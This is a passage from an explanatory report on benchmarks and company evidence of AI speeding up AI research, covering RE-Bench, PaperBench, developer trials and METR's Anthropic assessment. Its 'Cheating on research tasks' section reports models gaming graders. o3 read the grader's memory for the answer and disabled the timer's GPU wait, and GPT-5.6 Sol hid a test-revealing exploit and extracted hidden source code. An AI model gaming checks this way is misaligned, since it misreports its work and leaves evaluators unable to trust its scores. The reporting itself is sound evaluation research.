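| Fine-tuning script | Make a script that fine-tunes a language model run faster without changing its behaviour | Running time |
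| Kernel | Write a GPU kernel that calculates running totals over a long list | Running time |
| Broken embedding | Repair a language model whose table for turning words into numbers is scrambled | Prediction error |
| Scaling law | Use small training runs to predict the best model size and training length for a much larger one | Quality of the prediction |
| Restricted architecture | Build a language model without using division or exponentiation | Prediction error |
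| Chatbot | Use reinforcement learning to turn GPT-2, a small model from 2019, into a chatbot | Share of comparisons won against a fixed opponent |
| Coding scaffold | Write prompts and a scaffold that help GPT-3.5 solve contest problems in the language Rust | Share of problems solved |

Only the kernel environment resembles KernelBench. The restricted-architecture environment requires some invention, because an ordinary Transformer's attention mechanism uses both forbidden operations and the agent has to find a substitute that still learns. In the scaling-law environment, the agent can't check its score as it works, so it has to judge from its own experiments how good its prediction is.

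The seven raw scores have different units. Wijk and colleagues put them on one scale by giving the starting solution 0 and a strong reference solution 1:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{start}}{\text{reference} - \text{start}}$$

This formula uses the logarithms of running times. If the starting script takes 8 minutes and the reference takes 2, the reference halves the time twice. An agent that gets the time down to 4 minutes halves it once and scores 0.5. An agent that beats the reference scores more than 1.

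The human baseline comes from 61 experts, who made 71 attempts of eight hours each. They improved on the starting solution in 82% of attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24%, so the tasks were hard but possible in a working day. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, the leading models of the time.

With two hours per environment, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. For the 32-hour comparison, Wijk and colleagues took the best of several separate attempts that added up to 32 hours, which for a person meant four attempts of eight hours.

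The two-hour result makes the agents look somewhat better than they are. A person new to the code spends much of the first two hours reading it and getting it to run, while the agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as the experts. But the agents gained little from long sessions. They often kept to a wrong assumption and overlooked evidence against it, so their best results came from many short attempts that each started afresh. The experts learned from what went wrong and kept improving.

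The kernel environment was one of the agents' successes. An agent running o1-preview wrote a faster kernel than any of the human experts who tried, though the experts did better overall when given enough time. Anyone who had tested only kernel writing in 2024 would have badly overestimated how good agents were at research engineering compared with people.

Those models are now two years old. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that RE-Bench became part of the larger set of tasks METR uses to measure time horizons (the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long it takes a skilled person). By early 2026, even an expanded version of that set was "nearly saturated", according to METR's *Progress Report December–February 2026*. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper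 limit to the model's ability. METR's November capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks, so people have mostly lost the lead they had in 2024 on this type of work.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tested people and AI working together on a task much like RE-Bench's fine-tuning script. Participants had eight hours of their own working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, with help from either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The better model still made a large difference when people were directing the work. However, this was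 a pilot on a single task, and it compared only the two models, so it doesn't give the speedup over working without AI.

### Competitions, replications and speedruns

OpenAI's MLE-bench, released in October 2024, consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from a set of data. An AI agent has 24 hours to train a model for each one, and a program checks whether its predictions would have won a medal on the human leaderboard. In the original tests, o1-preview won at least a bronze in 16.9% of the competitions. When OpenAI gave it eight attempts at each and counted the best, this rose to 34.1%. An agent called ML-Master 2.0 had reached 56.4% by January 2026.

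To win a medal, an agent has to choose a type of model, decide which experiments are worth the time, and recognise when a model does well only on data it has already seen. KernelBench barely tests these research skills. However, the competition's organisers have already picked the question, collected the data and fixed the metric. Many winning solutions are also public, so the language model behind the agent may have been trained on them. OpenAI checked GPT-4o for this effect and found no sign that it did better on competitions it was more familiar with.

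PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, tests whether agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The agent reads the paper but is not allowed to see its authors' code. It has to write its own, run the experiments and get similar results. OpenAI worked with the papers' authors to break each replication into small requirements, 8,316 in all, and a language model checks them one by one. An agent can therefore earn partial credit, for example if it implements the method correctly but never gets the main experiment to run.

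The best agent in the original tests, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21%. On three of the papers, OpenAI also compared o1 with people who held or were studying for doctorates in machine learning. The people scored 41.4% after 48 hours, and o1 scored 26.6%. As in RE-Bench, the model led at first and the people overtook it later, here after about a day. The agents earned most of their marks for writing code and did much worse at running the experiments and matching the published results. These scores come from the same generation of models as the first RE-Bench results, so they don't show what agents can do now, but they do show that agents can be much better at writing research code than at getting a finished result from it.

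The NanoGPT speedrun began as a contest between human enthusiasts. The goal is to train a small language model to a set prediction error in the least time on eight H100 GPUs. Training took 45 minutes at the start, and by mid-2025 contestants had cut it to under three. Faster kernels account for part of the speedup, but contestants may also change the model's design and training method. Muon, the training method behind one of the *D2K-Bench* kernel tasks, came out of this contest.

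A speedrunner also has to deal with noise. Two training runs with identical code end with slightly different errors because they start from different random weights, so a change that seems to help in one run may have done nothing. The contest's rules therefore require enough repeated runs to show that the result is unlikely to be luck, whereas a KernelBench kernel only has to pass the tests and run faster.

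In 2025, researchers at Meta turned 19 of the speedrun's records into tasks. The agent started from one record and had to reach the next, sometimes with a detailed description of the improvement a human contestant had found. The best models of the time struggled even when given the description, so they couldn't reliably implement a known idea in this setting, let alone come up with one.

METR now tests new models before release with Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of the NanoGPT speedrun. It recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September 2026 and published them in November (METR, 2026). METR judged the model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", mainly because of its strong performance on the speedrun and Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and in an interview. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI R&D but thought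 it unlikely. Anthropic could review and edit METR's text before METR signed off on it.

METR limited the first of these judgments to verifiable tasks. A model that does well on the speedrun can come up with improvements, test them and tell a real gain from a lucky run. But the speedrun's goal is fixed, and timing a run shows within minutes whether a change helped. In most research, nobody knows beforehand which number to improve, or whether improving it will matter.

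These benchmarks can be compared by what someone has settled before the agent starts:

| Benchmark | Settled beforehand | Left to the agent | Who or what grades it |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | The exact calculation and the input sizes | How to code it | A program |
| RE-Bench | The goal and the metric | The method, small experiments and what to conclude from them | A program |
| MLE-bench | The question, the data and the metric | The type of model, how to train it and how to check it | A program, against human results |
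| PaperBench | The question, the method and roughly what the results should be | Writing the code and getting the experiments to work | A language model with a list of requirements |
| NanoGPT speedrun | The target error and the hardware | Ideas for improvements, and whether each one is real | A timer, with a check on the error |

In all five benchmarks, someone else chooses the research question, and the agent never has to decide whether a line of research is worth another month of work. The speedrun comes closest to covering the whole process from idea to result, which is probably why METR gives it so much weight.

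### Cheating on research tasks

Models also cheat on broader research benchmarks, much as they produce false speedups on kernel benchmarks. In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 runs on RE-Bench, or 30%. On HCAST, a larger collection of METR's software tasks, o3 cheated in only 8 of 1,087 runs. METR thought the difference was probably because o3 could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench but usually couldn't on HCAST.

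In one run of the kernel environment, o3 submitted a program that searched the grader's memory for the correct answer, which the grader had already calculated, and returned it without doing any calculation of its own. The program also disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the GPU to finish. METR asked o3 ten times whether its behavior in another case of cheating matched the user's intentions, and it answered no each time. This suggests that o3 wasn't simply confused about the purpose of the task.

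METR kept finding the same behaviour in later models. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) notes that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of cheating. A year later, METR (2026) found a higher rate of detected cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run on its standard scaffold. In its intermediate submissions for one task, the model hid an exploit that revealed information about the secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

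METR concluded that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated attempts to cheat. Counting a cheat as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting it as a failure may make the score too low, because some models could have solved the task honestly, as they did when Zhang and colleagues closed the loopholes in KernelBench. METR also thinks the wording of the prompt can affect how often a model cheats, so two evaluators could get different cheating rates from the same model.

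Giving an agent more freedom makes a benchmark more like research, but it also gives the agent more places to look for the answer instead of working it out. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review before the scores are settled. This review makes a supposedly automatic benchmark a good deal slower and more expensive to run.

### Research work with no automatic score

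METR has also begun to test work that a program can't grade. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used Sunlight, a task in which an agent carries out open-ended research and writes a report on it, and Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a dataset that tests conceptual reasoning. METR (2026) had ten working days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 and gave it five tasks, including the speedrun and LMCA.

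These tests are small, so METR used them to complement other evidence when it assessed Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with one of the company's researchers, and on what it already knew about earlier models.

Open-ended tasks can expose mistakes that a benchmark with a fixed metric would miss. When METR gave Mythos 5 an open-ended research task in June, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. It couldn't have made the first mistake on the speedrun, because the speedrun's rules fix the measure of success. METR failed to find the same model's limits with 38 hard software tasks, but judged that it was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

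In one task from the November 2026 capability update, models had to design new AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff graded the designs. This is a fair sample of the early stages of research. To design a good evaluation, a researcher has to decide what is worth measuring, find a task that measures it, and foresee how a model might pass without having the ability being tested. A design can look thorough and still measure the wrong thing, and it may take someone who has built such tests to notice.

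Press coverage of the result seems inconsistent. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, says METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also says that newer models such as Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" on this task, while models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". It's odd to say that no design was useful if some were above the bar for usefulness, even narrowly.

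The two statements probably answer different questions. Faisal (2026) makes a narrower negative claim in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, that none of the designs was good enough for METR to use. A grader can think a proposal is just about worth having as a starting point for a colleague to develop, without wanting to run it as it stands. On this reading, Opus 5.5 was producing borderline proposals, but METR still hadn't adopted any. If so, "none was useful" is too strong a description of the best models, and "above the bar" doesn't mean that AI systems are now designing METR's evaluations.

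The other task was to score philosophical arguments, and the models fell short of human performance. AI researchers often need a similar skill, because they have to judge arguments that no experiment can settle soon, such as whether a test measures deception or whether a result on small models will hold for large ones. The task is weakened by its reliance on human scores, which are themselves judgments. If good philosophers disagree about an argument, a model's score that differs from the human average may be wrong or may match the minority view.

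Both results rest on few tasks, and Faisal points out that for the new suite as a whole, METR mostly estimated how long the work would take a person. The results are good evidence that the best models still had weaknesses in judgment in late 2026, but poor evidence of how fast those weaknesses are shrinking. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

### How steady progress can look like none

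Part of the difficulty is that pass-or-fail grading can hide progress. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes how someone who asks each new model for research ideas, and always finds the ideas not quite good enough, can feel that nothing is changing even though each model gets closer.

A made-up example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose METR's staff could score each design for quality and would use any design that scored at least 100. The scores of one model's designs follow a bell curve around that model's average, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each new model raises the average by 10 points.

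| Model | Average mark | Chance that a design is usable | Usable designs expected in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 0.003% | 0.0006 |
| Second | 70 | 0.1% | 0.03 |
| Third | 80 | 2.3% | 0.5 |
| Fourth | 90 | 16% | 3 |

A reviewer who read 20 designs from each model would probably find nothing usable from the first two and quite possibly nothing from the third. The fourth would then seem like a sudden breakthrough, although it improved no more than the others had. So a count of zero usable designs could come from models that have stopped improving or from models that are close to being useful. The grades are more informative than the count, and they rose from clearly below the standard for a usable design to around it in a year.

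The example also shows why people should be wary of extrapolating from "borderline". If the marks rise steadily, usable designs could become common within one or two more models. But nobody has a scale like this for research judgment, and going from borderline to usable may be harder than the earlier improvements.

### Why checkable skills run ahead

The main reason to expect models to be better at work that a program can grade is that reinforcement learning needs a very large number of scores. Suppose a training run needs 100,000 graded attempts. If a program can test each kernel in ten seconds, the grading takes about 280 hours of GPU time, which a company can spread over many machines and finish in an afternoon. An expert who needs half an hour to judge each research proposal would take 50,000 hours to grade the same number, or about 25 years of full-time work.

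Expert grading is expensive, and experts disagree about which proposals are good. A company can use a language model as the grader instead, as PaperBench does, but training then rewards whatever that model scores highly. The kernel exploits showed that models in training find flaws in a grader even when the task is as well defined as multiplying two matrices, and a grader of research proposals has many more flaws to find.

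Benchmark builders and model trainers both want tasks with a quick and reliable score. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calls this a selection bias towards clear-cut tasks and away from the messiness of real work. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) makes a similar point about well-defined, self-contained tasks. As a result, benchmarks mostly sample the skills that companies find easiest to train, so measured ability can rise faster than general ability even if nobody cheats or trains on the test tasks.

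There is some evidence that this happens. When Epoch AI looked for acceleration in AI progress, it found none on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of deliberately unusual machine-learning problems that models had to solve without external tools. Epoch AI suggests that this is because recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on working without tools. WeirdML is also scored automatically, so lack of practice may have held progress back there, rather than difficulty with grading. Epoch AI also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models arrived, which is too little to rule out an acceleration.

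In METR's original study of time horizons, from March 2025, agents did worse on messier tasks, which were less neatly specified and more like ordinary work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that no model in that study succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half of the tasks. METR later found that agents' performance also dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. Code can pass every test and still lack the documentation or structure that a colleague would need to use it.

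Models also appear to be improving at work that a program can't check. The change in METR's grades for evaluation design was in work with no automatic score, and Kinniment and colleagues report improvement on hard-to-score tasks more generally. In the Anthropic experiment that The Next Web described, Claude did better on difficult decisions from real research sessions in April 2026 than it had five months earlier.

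Some of this improvement may be a side effect of training on checkable work. An agent that has run thousands of experiments for a reward has practiced noticing errors and dropping ideas that fail, and those habits could help it design an evaluation. Companies may also have found better ways to train judgment directly. The published results aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. If judgment improves as a by-product of training on coding and mathematics, it should keep improving as long as those skills do, but if it depends on expert feedback, it will improve only as fast as companies can collect that feedback.

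Epoch AI has built a benchmark, InnovationEval, that tests more directly whether AI can automate AI R&D. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports early evidence from the benchmark and concludes that AI cannot do so yet.

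## Does benchmark success carry over to work inside AI companies?

Benchmarks measure how well an AI system works alone on a task that somebody prepared for it. Inside a company, tasks don't come prepared this way, and people spend part of their day instructing the system and checking its work. The cleanest way to test whether AI still makes them more productive is an experiment that randomly allows or forbids AI use. METR ran such an experiment in early 2025.

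### A randomised trial on real work

METR recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks their projects needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They completed 246 tasks. When they could use AI, most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

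InfoQ's *AI Coding Tools Underperform in Field Study with Experienced Developers* (2025) reports that experienced developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI coding tools than without them. The sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval ran from about 2% to 40% slower.

The developers didn't notice the slowdown. Before the trial they expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20%. A company that asks its staff how much AI helps them could get equally wrong answers.

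These developers knew their code so well that an assistant could add little to their knowledge, and they had to bring its output up to the standards of a mature project. Someone new to the code might have saved time. The models are also very old now.

METR (2025) then ran a longer replication and gave an update in February (METR, 2026). Developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took 4% less. The confidence intervals were wide, from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second, so neither result rules out a small slowdown. METR thought AI was probably helping developers more than it had a year earlier, but considered the data weak evidence of how much more.

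The replication ran into a new problem when many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably saves the most time on those tasks, so without them the trial's estimate of the time saved is likely too low. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which makes it hard to say how long any one task took. METR decided to change the experiment's design.

### Code that passes the tests but not the review

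A model with good test scores may still save little time if people have to fix the work that the tests accepted. METR studied this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. An agent writes a change to the project's code, called a patch, and automated tests check whether it solves the problem. Anthropic and OpenAI regularly cite their SWE-bench Verified scores, according to The Decoder.

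METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three of these projects whether they would accept the agents' patches. They reviewed 296 patches from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. METR asked them to review as they normally would but to ignore missing tests, which made the review easier to pass than a real one.

Reviewers aren't consistent, so METR also slipped in 47 human-written patches that the projects had adopted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68 to correct for this inconsistency. For example, if a model attempts 100 problems, 60 of its patches pass the tests, and the maintainers would accept 24, its test score is 60% and its adjusted acceptance rate is 24% divided by 0.68, or about 35%.

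The actual gap was about that size, with adjusted acceptance rates averaging 24 percentage points below test scores. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches had only stylistic faults, while others broke another part of the program or didn't solve the problem.

METR also found weak evidence that the gap was growing. Acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only models that were the best when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend. The reasons for rejection did change. Claude 4 Opus had barely more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were due to code quality alone.

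METR doesn't take these results as a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt and never saw the reviewer's comments, while a human developer would normally revise the patch and resubmit it. Better prompts might also have fixed many of the faults. OpenAI points out that tests taken from real projects can also be too strict, because they were written to check one particular solution. METR checked a small sample for this problem and found that the grader had rejected valid patches for only 1 of 27 problems.

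The best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified at the time of the developer trial. METR says the maintainers' verdicts make the slowdown slightly less surprising, because a patch that passes the tests may still need a lot of work from the developer who accepts it.

This should be less of a problem for kernels, where speed and correct output matter more than tidy code. But it still occurs, since most sets of winning kernels in *FastKernels* failed inside complete models.

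### What OpenAI's agents finish without help

Both METR studies used models from 2024 and 2025 on open-source projects. AI companies have newer models, private code and much larger computing budgets, so their own records are more direct evidence of how useful AI is in their work, although the companies choose what to publish.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents were completing a larger share of the research tasks its staff gave them. Between March and October, the agents' success rate without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

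These percentages are estimates, and OpenAI's September report explains the basic method. An AI agent reads the records of the coding sessions and judges whether each one succeeded, and OpenAI groups the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. It updated the method before comparing March with October.

Leaving out the uncertain cases is reasonable, but it biases the sample towards tasks with verifiable results, such as getting a program to run or fixing a bug. When the agent has suggested an experiment or interpreted a puzzling result, the session often has no clear outcome and is left out. The success rates therefore have the same bias as benchmarks, even though they come from real work.

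The judge can also make mistakes. If agents really succeed on 20% of tasks and the judge wrongly passes 10% of the failures, the measured success rate is 28%. An agent that gets better at making unfinished work look finished would raise the measured rate further.

A harder problem is that researchers choose what to delegate. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the figures don't isolate changes in the agents' ability. To illustrate how much this could matter, suppose every two-to-four-hour task is either easy or hard for an agent.

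| | Easy tasks, as a share of those delegated | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 50% | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| October, same agents and easier tasks | 90% | 40% | 10% | 37% |
| October, better agents and the same tasks | 50% | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| October, better agents and harder tasks | 20% | 70% | 30% | 38% |

Measured success is almost the same in the second and fourth rows, even though the agents have improved enormously in one and not at all in the other. OpenAI's trend could understate or overstate the agents' improvement. Its researchers have been delegating longer and more high-level tasks, which would hide some of the improvement if the tasks within each time band also got harder. The researchers have also had months to learn which jobs the agents do well, which would exaggerate the improvement.

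Better delegation alone is unlikely to explain a doubling, given how much models improved on other tests over the same months. But the size of the real improvement is unknown. OpenAI could estimate it by giving October's agents a random sample of the tasks from March.

### Why 25% on inference code is hard to interpret

OpenAI also broke down the success rate by type of work from 1 August to 18 October. Agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a trained model and delivers its answers to users.

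Inference and serving tasks are the category closest to KernelBench, because kernels are part of the software involved. A system built on GPT-5.1, a much older model, produced a correct kernel for every KernelBench task, but OpenAI's agents in late 2026 finished a quarter of their inference and serving tasks without help.

Several differences could explain this. Unlike a KernelBench task, serving software runs on many GPUs, must handle unpredictable requests, and depends on a lot of other code. Kernels may also be a small part of the category, and OpenAI's researchers may use automated searches for the easy kernels and give agents only the difficult jobs. Without a separate figure for kernels, nobody can tell whether agents do well on them but badly on the surrounding work.

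The monitoring and serving code categories may contain tasks of very different lengths, so comparing them also doesn't show that serving code is three times as hard. An agent watching a training run mostly has to notice when a number goes wrong, and may do that for hours without making a difficult decision.

The agents succeeded without help on 25% of tasks, and some of the other 75% may have succeeded after a person stepped in. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, treats all of that 75% as failures. In the six months before September, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. An engineer who corrects an agent once and then gets working code has still saved time, perhaps a lot.

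### More activity at OpenAI

OpenAI's other figures mostly describe how much its researchers use agents. In mid-August, the research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher's daily use was worth a little over $600 at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and rose to $2,400 by October. Part of that rise may come from a switch to more expensive models. These figures measure what goes into research, so a night of agent work that finds nothing counts as much as one that finds something.

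The number of experiments per researcher, which is closer to a measure of output, reached a record in August. But OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot since 2025, and researchers with more GPUs run more experiments whether or not they have agents.

Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments weren't working. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team ended its sessions. Posts in a main technical support channel also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took up the questions. These declines suggest that agents have taken over much of the troubleshooting, which is useful work but a modest part of research. They are some of the more convincing evidence because they don't depend on an AI judge or on anyone's impression of their own speed. High-level planning was still a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

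OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. This suggests that they value the agents highly, but they didn't have to make the trade, and even sincere answers can be wrong. Developers in METR's trial sincerely reported a time saving that hadn't happened. METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in a risk report, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

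### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind looked for an effect of AI on the pace of its own progress and found none. It published its findings in October 2026, the same month as Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety and security report on the first Gemini 4 model. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number, had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, and Google DeepMind attributed this to increased computing power and investment by the organisation.

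About seven weeks later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to say something different. He described recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). According to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026), this involves AI systems helping researchers to design models, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs. Kavukcuoglu did not say that the process runs on its own.

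The two accounts can both be true. Suppose each step up the index takes more work than the last, because researchers have already found the easy improvements. A lab with the same staff and tools would then slow down. If AI does the extra work, progress stays steady and AI is a major factor in it. A steady trend therefore shows that AI and everything else together haven't raised the rate of progress, but it doesn't prove that AI contributes little.

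The situation may also have changed between the two statements. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but these were variants with different trade-offs between speed and depth, and a company can release models more often without improving them any faster. The October finding is the better evidence about pace because it compares measured scores with an earlier trend, whereas Kavukcuoglu gave an explanation in an interview, and the press reports of it contain no estimate of the effect's size.

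### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of a company so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed around fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, which it mostly used to analyse the data. These details come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

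METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and wouldn't have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The published case for this rests mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's index gives each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and chooses the values that best fit this formula:

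$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

Here *a* describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because every benchmark has its own difficulty, the index can place models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

METR estimated that AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

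The best published evidence that AI speeds up work inside a company is a combination of benchmark scores. It can show that Anthropic's models are getting better at benchmarks faster than before, but not that benchmark success carries over to other work, because no other work goes into the number. METR calls the link to broader real-world ability uncertain. Press reports often leave out this limit. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

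The index also becomes less reliable as models approach the top of the tests. With *a* set to 1, a one-unit gain in ability raises a model's score from 50% to 73% if the model starts level with the benchmark's difficulty, but only from 95% to 98% if it starts three units above. A few badly written questions could hide a change that small, or produce one when ability hasn't improved. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

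### Was AI the cause?

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80% of it. That figure is a share of the increase in speed, not a share of the research. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its old rate, AI would account for 80% of the increase, and without AI the company would be progressing at 1.2 times the old rate.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power, the obvious rival explanation, didn't cause the speedup. But it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, which is part of the period that the 1.9 figure covers. The earlier rate might also have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like a speedup.

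A change in training methods could have a similar effect. Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, brought a one-off jump in scores and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. METR's earlier period includes almost a year without reasoning models, which lowers the rate it compares the recent one against. But the shift to these models can't explain all of Anthropic's acceleration, because the company released its first one in February 2025, well before October.

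Another possibility is that Anthropic has put more effort into skills that benchmarks cover. METR's results from other companies are ambiguous on this point. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which could exaggerate the later acceleration, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

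The estimate also depends on models that outsiders can't test. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and that the rate otherwise didn't change. That argument is much harder to defend when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz has no doubt about the conclusion and thinks the acceleration was already obvious.

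METR also saw evidence beyond the index, including internal measures of progress in training and forecasts of future models. But Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could speed up its competitors. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, but readers still can't check the reasoning. The redacted evidence wasn't conclusive either, since METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) also reports that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI was the cause.

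METR acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Halfway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. None of this suggests that METR inflated the result. According to Mowshowitz, the METR team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration.

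METR found in its interviews that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described early signs that it might soon. If METR is right about what caused Anthropic's acceleration, most of it came from AI while people were still in charge of the central work, so the figure would reflect research acceleration rather than full automation. The distinction matters for policy because Anthropic's safety rules contain a threshold for acceleration. Cotra believes the company has crossed that threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

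### Why the companies' results are hard to compare

Google DeepMind and METR each looked at a capability index. Google DeepMind found a steady trend, while METR found that the rate of improvement had doubled. The difference may arise because Anthropic is getting more out of its AI systems. But the two indexes may not contain the same benchmarks, and each company decides which tests to run on its models. The result also depends on when the earlier period ends and which models are included, since METR's figure fell to 1.4 when it added other developers' models. OpenAI's success rates measure finished tasks instead, so they could double without any change in the pace of progress if those tasks weren't limiting the research.

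The companies also have conflicting incentives. Investors may like to hear that AI is speeding up a company's research, while regulators may take it as a reason to step in. METR had no product to sell, so its assessment is the most credible of the three in that respect, but Anthropic controlled what METR could publish.

OpenAI has proposed that AI companies publish indicators of how far AI is speeding up AI development. Common definitions would remove some of the differences between companies' figures, but they wouldn't separate AI's contribution from the effects of more GPUs, new staff or a good idea. A randomised trial inside a company could do that, for example by giving the newest agents to a random half of its research teams a few months before the rest.

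Such a trial would be expensive, and researchers would probably resist it. METR has already seen open-source developers hold back tasks that they might have to do without AI. A cheaper version would let everyone keep an older model, as METR did in its pilot with Opus 4.6 and Fable 5. That would measure how much the latest model adds, but not AI's total contribution.

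## What can forecasts take from benchmark scores?

Forecasters want to know when AI systems will take over all the coding in AI research, and then the rest of the research. No benchmark measures either event, so forecasters extend the trend in a rising score and argue that some future value corresponds to one of these events. They can be wrong about the trend or about the value.

### Why percentages make poor trend lines

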